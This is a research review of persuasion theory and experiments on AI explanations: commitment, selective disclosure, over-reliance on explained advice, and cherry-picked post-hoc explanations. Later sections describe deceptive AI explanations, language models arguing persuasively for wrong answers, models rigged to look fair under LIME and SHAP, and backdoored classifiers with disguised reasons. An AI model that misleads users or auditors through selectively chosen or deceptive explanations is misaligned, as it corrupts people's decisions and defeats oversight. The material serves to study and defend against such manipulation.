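Fréchette and colleagues score senders by the correlation described earlier, but they replace the real receiver's guess with the guess a perfect Bayesian reasoner would make. Full disclosure scores 1, useless messages score 0, and the vendor's best policy scores 1/2.

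At ρ = 0.8, senders broke their promises in the directions that the theory predicts. Under the unverifiable rule, which let them lie, they went back on promises to be honest about blue balls. Their announced policies scored 0.43, and their secret revisions scored 0.02. Under the verifiable rule, they couldn't lie, but they proved that a ball was red after promising to keep quiet about it. Their announced policies scored 0.83, and their revisions scored 0.99.

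The next table combines the announced and revised policies, weighted by ρ.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As predicted, stronger commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable messages less informative. Under full commitment, verifiable messages were more than twice as informative as unverifiable ones (0.77 against 0.34), although theory predicts no difference. The gap was about as large when measured from receivers' actual guesses (0.68 against 0.22).

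Fréchette and colleagues see this gap as a new reason to make information harder to misreport. By that argument, users could benefit from being able to check explanations even if the provider already follows a published policy.

### Senders who ignore their own promise

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *commitment blindness*, in which a sender who can make a binding promise behaves like one who can't. A commitment-blind sender who can lie announces a policy of always saying "red", which a rational receiver ignores. One who can't lie announces a policy of proving that red balls are red and staying silent about blue ones, which reveals everything. Commitment blindness therefore lowers the score when senders can lie and raises it when they can't.

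The versions with ρ = 0.8 show how the same person behaves with and without a binding promise. Fréchette and colleagues sorted the senders' strategies under each rule into four groups with a clustering algorithm. Commitment blindness fitted 30% of strategies under the unverifiable rule, and those scored 0.01 on average. It fitted 33% under the verifiable rule, and those scored 0.94 on average. The group closest to the theory made up 46% of strategies under the unverifiable rule and 23% under the verifiable rule.

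Lying aversion can't explain the whole pattern, because it would make unverifiable messages more informative than predicted, but they were less informative. Only 9% of the unverifiable strategies seemed to reflect a mild aversion to lying.

Receivers' poor reasoning alone can't explain the gap between the verifiable and unverifiable scores either. The score is calculated for a perfect reasoner, so real receivers could affect it only by changing what senders did. Fréchette and colleagues worked out which sender policies would have earned the most from the receivers in the experiment. These policies scored 0.60 with unverifiable messages and 0.75 with verifiable ones, which accounts for about a third of the gap. The 0.60 is also above 1/2, while the actual unverifiable score was well below it.

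A simulation that combined the typical strategies with random mistakes reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap. The researchers took the typical strategies for each rule from the data they were trying to explain, which weakens the support this result provides.

The experiment can't show why some senders were commitment-blind. They may have misunderstood the promise or misjudged the receivers, or the task may have been too hard. In *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) describe two further versions that bear on the task's difficulty. In one, they removed the option of sending no message, which senders don't need when messages are unverifiable, and the score at full commitment rose from 0.34 to 0.41. So part of the shortfall probably came from complexity.

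The other version raised the receiver's threshold to 3/4 without making the sender's task more complex. Senders revealed more, but the increase was only about a third of what the theory predicts.

### How receivers responded

Receivers took into account how binding the announced policy was. When it was certain to apply, they guessed red more often if its evidence for red was stronger, but when it had only a 20% chance of applying, the policy had little effect on their guesses.

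The receivers were far from perfect reasoners, though. In the version with two messages, they guessed red 57% of the time when red was more likely than not and 11% of the time when it was less likely, whereas a perfect reasoner would have guessed red 100% and 0% of the time. Some receivers occasionally guessed blue even when the ball was almost certainly red.

The wording of the message also affected receivers' guesses, though under the theory it shouldn't. When the evidence favoured red, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but 38% if it was "blue". Similarly, the heading "strong evidence" on a panel might be enough on its own to persuade some doctors.

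Almost nine in ten receivers were consistent, making more than 80% of their guesses as if they had a personal action threshold. About a quarter of these receivers had thresholds within five percentage points of a perfect reasoner's, and the rest were more sceptical or more gullible. When promises were weak and messages could not be verified, everyone who departed from perfect reasoning was too trusting.

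A sender who faces such a mixture should be more honest than the theory recommends. The score of 0.60 corresponds to saying "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of half. This extra honesty persuades some people who would refuse if the evidence only just favoured red.

### Fewer options and more practice

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, gave senders a more concrete task. They put two red cards and three blue cards into red or blue envelopes, one card in each. The receiver saw how the sender had assigned the cards, and then guessed the color of the card in an envelope that the computer picked at random. Senders did best to put both red cards and one blue card into red envelopes, so that two out of three red envelopes held a red card. Adding a second blue card would have made red and blue equally likely, which is too risky with real people because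 they might guess blue.

In pilot sessions with six possible arrangements and 16 paid rounds, the senders seemed to choose at random. Nguyen then cut the options to four, extended the game to 80 paid rounds and told senders how much each arrangement had earned on average. The share of senders who chose the best arrangement rose to about 70% by the end. Receivers did what the theory predicts in 91% of rounds. Since Nguyen made all three changes together, it isn't clear which helped the senders most.

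*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) simplified the choice further by giving senders three ready-made detectors to choose from. A ball was drawn from a box of three red and seven blue balls. One detector always reported its colour correctly, one gave no signal, and a biased one reported 20% of blue balls as red. In the last ten of 30 rounds, senders picked the biased detector, which is the choice the theory predicts, 70% of the time. When it signalled red, the ball was red with probability 68%, and receivers guessed red 86% of the time.

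People therefore seem able to find the profitable degree of dishonesty if someone lays out the options. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov's 2019 experiment fits this pattern. According to Fréchette and colleagues, it used a very simple task whose design already included part of the predicted behaviour, and senders' choices were close to the theory's predictions on average. Senders also gained more from receivers by designing information than by offering them money.

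Receivers may also resist persuasion for reasons other than mistakes in applying Bayes' rule. In a 2018 experiment by Au and Li, senders chose the receiver's posteriors directly, so receivers didn't have to calculate them. Wu and Ye report that receivers still responded less than the standard theory predicts. Au and Li's explanation is that receivers consider a sender who reveals too little unkind and punish the sender by ignoring the advice. The vendor's best policy is especially vulnerable to this, because a doctor who is exactly undecided loses nothing by refusing.

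### Silence and selected facts

In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, receivers responded to silence about as sensibly as they responded to the message "red". In other experiments, receivers have trusted silence too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could reveal or withhold a fact but couldn't falsify it. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders predicted this accurately on average.

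Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether an obvious omission would make receivers more suspicious. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, could reveal it or stay silent, and earned more the higher the receiver guessed. By the unravelling argument, receivers should take silence to mean 1, but they guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers. In a second version, the sender had two secret numbers and could reveal one while hiding the other. Senders disclosed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5%, because they expected receivers to notice the omission. But receivers did not become more suspicious, and their guesses about a hidden number stayed close to 3.

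AI explanations often select facts from a long list. The closest laboratory parallel is an experiment with 414 students, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026). An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, compared with 10% in a yellow urn. The rest carry B, C or D, and D is the strongest sign of a yellow urn. The sender knows the urn's colour, sees several balls drawn from it and shows the receiver up to one or up to three of them, depending on the version of the experiment. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more when the stated probability is higher.

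These results are for senders who could show three balls. The make-up of the urns determines the chance of drawing at least three As, and the scores are correlations with a perfect reasoner's answer.

| Balls the sender can choose from | Three As from a red urn | Three As from a yellow urn | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
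| 50 | nearly 100% | 89% | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Messages were more informative when senders had a moderate amount of evidence to choose from. With ten balls, senders with a red urn could usually show three As, unlike senders with a yellow urn. With 50 balls, almost everyone could, so three As revealed little about the urn's color. An explanation tool that picks three reasons from dozens of features may be closer to the 50-ball case.

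Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average when it was the sender's only ball, which is correct, and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. In the second case, the correct answer would have been about 50% if every sender had shown the best ball. Some senders didn't, so Farina and colleagues also calculated the best response to what senders actually did. Across the versions, receivers made between 64% and 80% of the adjustment they should have made, which puts them between the naive and sophisticated users of the previous section.

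A minority of senders, called *deception-averse*, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They made up 17% of senders in the version with three balls out of 50, and earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. Farina and colleagues say these senders made messages more informative than predicted.

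These results also suggest that requiring a fixed number of reasons would achieve little. Senders with 50 balls already showed 97% of the balls they were allowed to show (three each), and the problem was which ones they showed.

A sender can also combine a fact that the receiver can check with a claim that she can't. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tests this with a sender who has two scores from 1 to 9 and makes a claim about each. The receiver sees only one true score and should accept if the two scores add up to at least 11. When senders chose which score to reveal, they usually revealed the higher one and exaggerated the other. Receivers earned about as much as when they chose which score to see, partly because their own choices often missed the higher score.

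Fréchette and colleagues cite a 2020 study by de Clippel and Rozen, which found that senders deliberately made verifiable evidence hard to read even when they could commit fully to a policy.

### Senders with opposite interests

Wu and Ye also ran a version with two senders, one paid if the receiver guessed red and the other if she guessed blue. The red sender chose a detector first. The blue sender saw the result and then chose from a similar set, in which the biased detector favoured blue. In theory, the red sender should choose the accurate detector, because the blue sender can counter a biased one.

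The chance that a perfect reasoner would guess correctly rose from 87.9% with one sender to 95.6% with two, and receivers' actual success rate rose from 86% to 93%. But the blue sender's signals accounted for 73% of the gain in information. The red sender used the biased detector less than a lone sender did, but still chose it more often than any other detector. The red sender earned as much with the biased detector as with the accurate one, because the blue sender didn't always counter it effectively and receivers sometimes made mistakes.

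Competition between senders may also help receivers without making them more sceptical. Wu and Ye describe a 2019 experiment by Sheth in which competing senders disclosed more and receivers did better, although competition had little effect on what receivers inferred from silence.

### From students to AI providers

Commitment blindness may be much rarer among companies than among students. A company can test several explanation policies on thousands of users and keep the one that sells most, which gives it stronger feedback than Nguyen gave senders. If so, the advantage of verifiable explanations under full commitment could shrink towards the theoretical prediction of zero. Deception aversion may also fail to protect people. An employee may refuse to mislead a patient, but software that selects explanations to maximise sales won't avoid misleading ones unless someone designs it to.

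The receivers' mistakes seem more likely to carry over to real users, who have less to help them avoid these mistakes. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, receivers knew how many balls the sender could choose from, knew exactly what the sender wanted and learned the urn's colour after every round. A doctor rarely knows how many findings a tool could have shown her, and a refused loan applicant may never learn the real reason. Jin and colleagues' finding about feedback suggests that people in that position will be too trusting when information is withheld. But doctors have training and more at stake than a couple of dollars, so the size of the students' errors is a poor guide to the size of doctors' errors.

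The policies were also unusually easy to understand because there were only two states. In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, receivers could see the sender's announced policy for red and blue balls on a screen. A similar display could not show how a diagnostic tool treats every combination of symptoms, so users would probably respond less to a provider's promise than these students did to the sender's policy.

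Most of these experiments matched players at random in each round, so the student senders had no reputation to protect, unlike a vendor with regular customers.

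## Experiments on people who receive AI explanations

Unlike the laboratory games, most experiments with people who read AI explanations involve no provider with a stake in what people decide. They test the simpler question of whether explanations make people follow advice more often, and whether that increase occurs mainly when the advice is right.

### Explained diagnoses

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, report 3,855 paid diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 cases, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was correct about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as the symptoms that pointed to the disease.

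The researchers define accuracy as the probability a student finally gave to the correct diagnosis:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice with reasons | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Reasons therefore raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The paper's abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6 instead. The table's figures fit better with the overall gain of 3.2 points in the paper's results. They give a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9), while the abstract's figures would give 1.9.

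Showing reasons helped overall because the AI was usually right. If the benefit when the AI is right and the harm when it is wrong did not change for a less accurate AI, reasons would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below 44%, or 52% by the abstract's figures. A provider that wanted accurate diagnoses and one that only wanted its advice followed would both have shown reasons here, so the result doesn't distinguish helping from persuading.

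Most of the harm came when students had started with the right diagnosis. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, they ended up giving the right diagnosis 35.7% of the time if the AI gave no reasons and 21.3% of the time if it did.

### How accurate the advice seemed

Khanna and colleagues also estimate how reliable the students took the AI to be. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis 40% and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right with probability μ (mu) and its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives

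posterior = 0.4μ / [0.4μ + 0.6 × (1 − μ)/4]

With μ = 0.73, the student should move to 88%. A student who moves to 95% is behaving as if μ were about 0.88. Khanna and colleagues worked backwards in this way from each student's probabilities before and after the advice, and found these averages:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Advice with reasons | 88.2% | 79.2% |

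Students trusted the AI too much even when it gave no reasons, and reasons added three or four points. The right-hand column is the better evidence of over-reliance, because a student who can recognise bad advice should trust it less than the AI's average record warrants, and these students trusted it more. The left-hand column is harder to interpret, because a student who can recognise good advice should trust it more than that record warrants. The calculation also assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the student's. If the same symptom misleads both, their agreement is even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

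Before seeing the advice, the students predicted how much they would learn from it. They underestimated the effect of explained advice by 23%, so they might not have known to guard against it.

### Evaluators who made fewer correct overrides

Experienced evaluators can have a similar problem. Wright reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (September 2026) that written reasons reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a mistaken AI recommendation. The finding comes from a field experiment that Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures through annual competitions. They first described the experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025).

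In one experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real applications should go on to the next round of a health competition. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and written reasons. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application with AI help of either kind than without it.

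Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

A later paper from the same team, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that AI recommendations led to better screening than no AI, with or without reasons, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. But in the version that Wright quotes, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions, because screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly rejected an application.

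A company blog post, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, adds that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% when they worked alone. If that is right, the reasons changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. A company that tracked only the overall agreement rate would probably miss the problem.

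"Wrong" in this experiment means that a panel of four experts disagreed, and nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded. The experiment also covers only the first round of screening, when evaluators have little information. They may have more reason to check in later rounds.

The split between objective and subjective criteria fits the theory poorly. A sceptical user should discount reasons that she can't check, yet these were the reasons that influenced people. The screeners may still have been reasonable, since nothing suggested that GPT-4 stood to gain from rejections, and unverifiable advice can be informative when both sides want the same thing. But people might be just as trusting of a provider that is trying to sell them something.

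These results also differ from the two field findings on withheld explanations, in which giving reasons either did not change clinicians' trust or led uncertain employees to accept fewer recommendations. This may be because the fashion company's employees saw a simple formula that they could second-guess, whereas a language model writes an argument for its conclusion.

### When people catch the mistakes

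Whether people check an explanation depends partly on how much work it takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

People might recover from more of an AI's errors when it shows only its estimated chance of being right than when it explains itself. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people recovered from 37.5% of errors when shown only the probability and 16.2% when given explanations. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised their paper, reported that the differences between the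 four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and dropped the word "persuasion".

Khanna and colleagues' data point the same way. Some of their students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy was:

| | Advice only | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

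Reasons did more damage when the AI gave probabilities than when it gave a single diagnosis, a result Khanna and colleagues emphasise. Students who saw probabilities still resisted bad advice better than those who saw a single diagnosis, with or without reasons, but they gained slightly less from good advice.

Expertise also helps. MIT News's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) reports that people without medical training deferred to AI assistance on skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught more of its errors. DHInsights describes a study in which a language model's explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy but did make their confidence match their accuracy more closely. Khanna and colleagues' students, by contrast, became more confident when they saw reasons for a wrong diagnosis. They were in their fourth to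 sixth years of medical school, so they may have understood the reasons but lacked the knowledge to find the flaws in them.

### Misleading explanations

Unlike the experiments so far, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tests explanations written to mislead. It uses 23,840 observations from 1,192 participants. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than deceptive labels without an explanation, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations.

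*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that when language models were asked to explain wrong answers, their explanations convinced both people and other models. The models often reframed the question or presented only the details that favoured the wrong answer, so they could persuade without inventing facts. The theory covers both techniques, the first as persuasion by interpretation and the second as selective disclosure.

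Providers could also steer people using only true statements. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used a language model to write product recommendations meant to draw buyers towards sustainable options, for example by mentioning what similar customers choose. A second model judged that the verified facts supported 99.2% of the explanations and contradicted none. Fact-checking would find little wrong with such explanations, whether the goal was sustainability or profit.

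The experiment closest to the theory's honest but one-sided provider is *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Four steps of the analysis offered two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists didn't know that anyone had assigned it a preference.

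The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for these four steps predicted 82% of the final policy recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the specialists later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

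This is a large effect, but the choices were unusually easy to influence. Someone who sees two options as equally good is already at her action threshold, so even a weak argument can decide her choice, and she may lose nothing by going along with it. The experiment doesn't show whether the specialists were convinced or didn't mind which option they chose. But someone with an interest in the final recommendation could exploit a series of such choices using only defensible arguments.

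The agent's preference was random, so it couldn't favour an option only when the facts made that option easy to sell. A provider in the theory does this, and it also learns what persuades its users and adjusts. The specialists had no chance to discount advice from a source with a known interest. A more direct test would pay some providers for accurate decisions and others for each sale, let both choose their explanations, and tell only half of the users how their provider is paid. Without such a test, the best evidence on whether users would become suspicious enough comes from an experiment with coloured balls, in which students only partly allowed for selection.

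### Explanations that people would rather not see

A provider may not need to hide an awkward explanation if users choose not to open it. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked participants to act as loan officers and allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarises the December 2025 version of the study, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option.

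Chan varied the user's incentive rather than the provider's by paying some participants more if the loan was repaid. These participants were keener to see the prediction than those whose pay didn't depend on repayment. But in a version that drew attention to fairness, they were also about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants apparently skipped the explanation to avoid learning that a profitable recommendation depended on race or gender.

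This avoidance affects borrowers because the explanations did change decisions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) reports that participants were more likely to override the AI when they saw that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions, although the researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and its explanations. A lender that offers a full explanation behind a button could still expect many of its staff not to press it.

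People also undervalue explanations when they have nothing to feel guilty about. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then found out that the applicant had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they could disregard the label if it was based on the employment gap. Instead, they offered 25.6% less. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic.

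### Labels in a market with bad systems

People have to choose an AI system before they can read its explanations. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which participants could do tasks themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand them to one of ten AI systems. Some systems were "lemons", economists' term for products whose poor quality buyers can't see. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, and the researchers varied the number of lemons and which scores participants saw.

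With no scores, participants used AI too little when lemons (bad AI systems) were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little over ten rounds. When shown only the accuracy score, participants delegated about as often as without scores but chose better systems, which improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. This benefit shrank when most of the systems were bad.

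Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure of quality only in the market with the most low-quality systems. Participants avoided the bad systems but gave only about 58% of the tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time. Even with this information, they earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating every task.

Partial disclosure succeeded because every system in those conditions showed the same type of score, and providers could not choose which. If each provider could choose which score to publish, it would pick the more flattering one, and naive buyers would overestimate the other.

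### The same cut-off for better or worse decisions

Pooling can also help users. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) start from the persuasion model but give the designer and the user the same goal. Users, however, misjudge the AI's scores. If a loan specialist would wrongly refuse an applicant with a moderately good score, the designer can pool that applicant with stronger ones whom she would approve.

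They tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who earned a bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the exact score, and others saw only whether it was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. Under the theory, the best cut-off was 50%, the point at which someone who relied on the AI alone should start approving loans. Participants with that cut-off were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

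The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. In a job where specialists do have such information, a coarser score could make it harder to combine their information with the AI's.

An example with invented numbers shows how similar this design is to a self-interested one. Suppose the AI's estimates of the probability of repayment are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Approving loans with an estimate of 0.5 or higher would give the most correct decisions, but a cautious specialist approves only if she thinks repayment is at least 65% likely.

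| What she sees | Loans approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 35% | 73% |
| Whether it is above 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Whether it is above 0.3 | 70% | 71% |

The average score above 0.5 is 0.75, so she approves all of those loans, including the ones she would have wrongly refused. The average score above 0.3 is 0.65, which is just enough for her to approve those loans too, though she should refuse about 29% of them. A designer who wants correct decisions sets the cutoff at 0.5, while one who earns a fee on every loan sets it at 0.3.

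In the real trial, the 50% cut-off gave more accurate decisions than the other two. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cut-off for each specialist from her past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. A fee-earning lender could use the same records to find the lowest cut-off that each specialist would still act on. The trial's messages at least stated the cut-off, so a specialist could see that "above 30%" was weak support. If the message had been "recommended", she would have had to guess how strong the support was.

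## Computer experiments on explanation software and language models

Researchers can run explanation software on standard datasets, without human readers, to find out how many explanations a provider could choose from and whether anyone could detect the choice. They can also assign language models the roles of provider and user to test whether the theory's predictions hold when the messages are ordinary text.

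### One decision, a hundred explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the provider would rather nobody could contest its decision. They argue that a complex model allows so many defensible explanations that an adversarial provider can pick a convenient one without doing anything an examiner could object to. The provider can choose:

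- the explanation method
- the settings of that method
- the model itself, from several that are about equally accurate
- the reference dataset, which is the group of people with whom some methods compare the applicant

One of their models predicted with 87% accuracy whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For the same person, SHAP weighted age heavily, while a counterfactual method gave the most weight to capital gains. On German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual.

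Changing the model had a similar effect. Two credit models had accuracies of 76% and 74%, but for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference dataset from one group to everyone moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

Their most worrying result comes from breast cancer data. They trained one model to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, which reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so a plausible chart of importance scores may not be evidence that a model has learned anything.

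A long list of valid explanations is likely to contain one that suits the provider. If each has a one-in-20 chance of doing so, independently of the others, the provider has a 40% chance of finding at least one among ten and a 99% chance among 100. A sophisticated user would then learn little from seeing such an explanation, for the same reason that three As revealed little about the urn when the student sender had 50 balls.

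### What an examiner can test

An examiner who can ask for the decision and the explanation in any case can check that the explanations are consistent with the model's behaviour. But Bordt and colleagues point out that she could use the same access to test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for men and women. She would also be designing the test herself instead of using one the provider chose.

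If an examiner also had the source code and training data, she could check that the provider had applied its method properly. She would still have no correct explanation to compare with the provider's, and no clear grounds for objecting to the provider's choice of one accurate model over another. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the explanations and test the system.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but argue that the provider still chooses what to measure. They also acknowledge that researchers can justify default values for some settings and rule out methods that are insensitive to the model. A rule that fixed the method, settings and reference data would remove much of the provider's freedom, though the provider could still choose the model.

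Their advice is also less useful to a refused applicant, who can't query the model and wants to know what to change. The line between cooperative and adversarial settings may also be too sharp. Under the theory, a rational user loses little from a small conflict of interest. Bordt and colleagues treat a company that develops a diagnostic aid with doctors as cooperative, but a vendor paid for each treatment would be a partial adversary.

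### Detecting a convenient choice

Some providers could even rig the model. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that looked fair under LIME and SHAP by exploiting the artificial cases these methods use to probe a model. That year, Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later proofs that, if an auditor relies on post-hoc explanations, a provider can make an unfair model look fair even when the model's predictions are public.

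Selection is harder to catch because every explanation on the list is true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define a cherry-picked explanation as one that isn't ranked first under the provider's own criterion. In their example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of these changes would have reversed the decision:

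| Changed features | Rank by fewest changes | Rank by shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 1 | 2 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 2 | 4 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 5 | 5 |

If the bank prefers the fewest changes, it should give the first explanation, which reveals that gender matters. But it can look at the list, pick the third explanation, and then state that it prefers the shortest distance between the old and new features. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who hears only the distance criterion would find nothing wrong.

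Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking with full access to the explanation procedure, partial access, or only the explanations. Detection was extremely limited even with full access. Ordinary variation between explanations often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over attempts to catch providers afterwards. In the theory's terms, the bank should commit to its criterion before it sees the list.

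Fixing the criterion doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, though. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone who already knows the prediction can learn about the model from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that fit the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity, roughly, by how well its models can fit random labels.

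They prove that counterfactuals fail this test if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, and that SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both can pass if the provider also guarantees that the model is simple enough. Suppose an applicant learns that they would score 5 points above the cut-off with an income of €35,000. From this alone, they can't be certain of the result at €36,000. If the bank also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 1 point per €1,000, the applicant knows that any income from €30,000 to €40,000 would be enough.

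Bordt also co-wrote this paper, so it extends the earlier argument but doesn't test it independently. It leaves open how much an uninformative explanation might influence people who don't know it is uninformative.

Other researchers have worked on the alternative that Bordt and colleagues recommend, which is to test the decisions themselves. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes an audit in which the provider has to decide a large set of cases without knowing which of them the auditor will use. If the auditor used 100 cases out of 10,000, a provider that wanted to falsify ten of those 100 answers would have to falsify about 1,000 of the 10,000. This makes the manipulation harder to carry out and easier to detect.

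### Whether written reasons match what drove the answer

A language model's written reasons raise a similar problem. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines models that classify a text and give reasons for the label. An attacker had tampered with their training so that a hidden trigger could change the label. Across five tasks, the label often changed without the model giving reasons properly grounded in the text, so poorly grounded reasons were a useful warning sign. This sign was much weaker when the attacker also disguised the explanation.

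The paper asks separately whether the reasons are grounded in the text, whether they support the label, and whether they caused the decision. Its tests gave a strong signal on the first question and a partial one on the second, and it calls the third an open problem. It concludes that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". For example, a justification in the drug-advert study could be grounded in the text and support the label without having caused the decision.

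### Language models as sender and receiver

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play three standard persuasion games in ordinary text. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters and an employer decides whom to hire. The professor gains from every hire, and the numbers are the same as in the vendor's problem, so the professor's best policy is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones.

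An algorithm repeatedly adjusted both models' prompts, for example by changing the tone of the letters, and looked for the versions that earned each side the most. It also copied the key parts of the professor's prompt into the employer's, so that the employer knew the policy. When the researchers reduced each letter to "recommend" or "don't recommend", the models came close to the theoretical solution. After ten rounds, a measure of how much they could still gain by changing strategy had fallen to about 0.1. Results were slightly worse with unrestricted letters. In both versions, the professor learned to describe strong students accurately and some weak students as strong.

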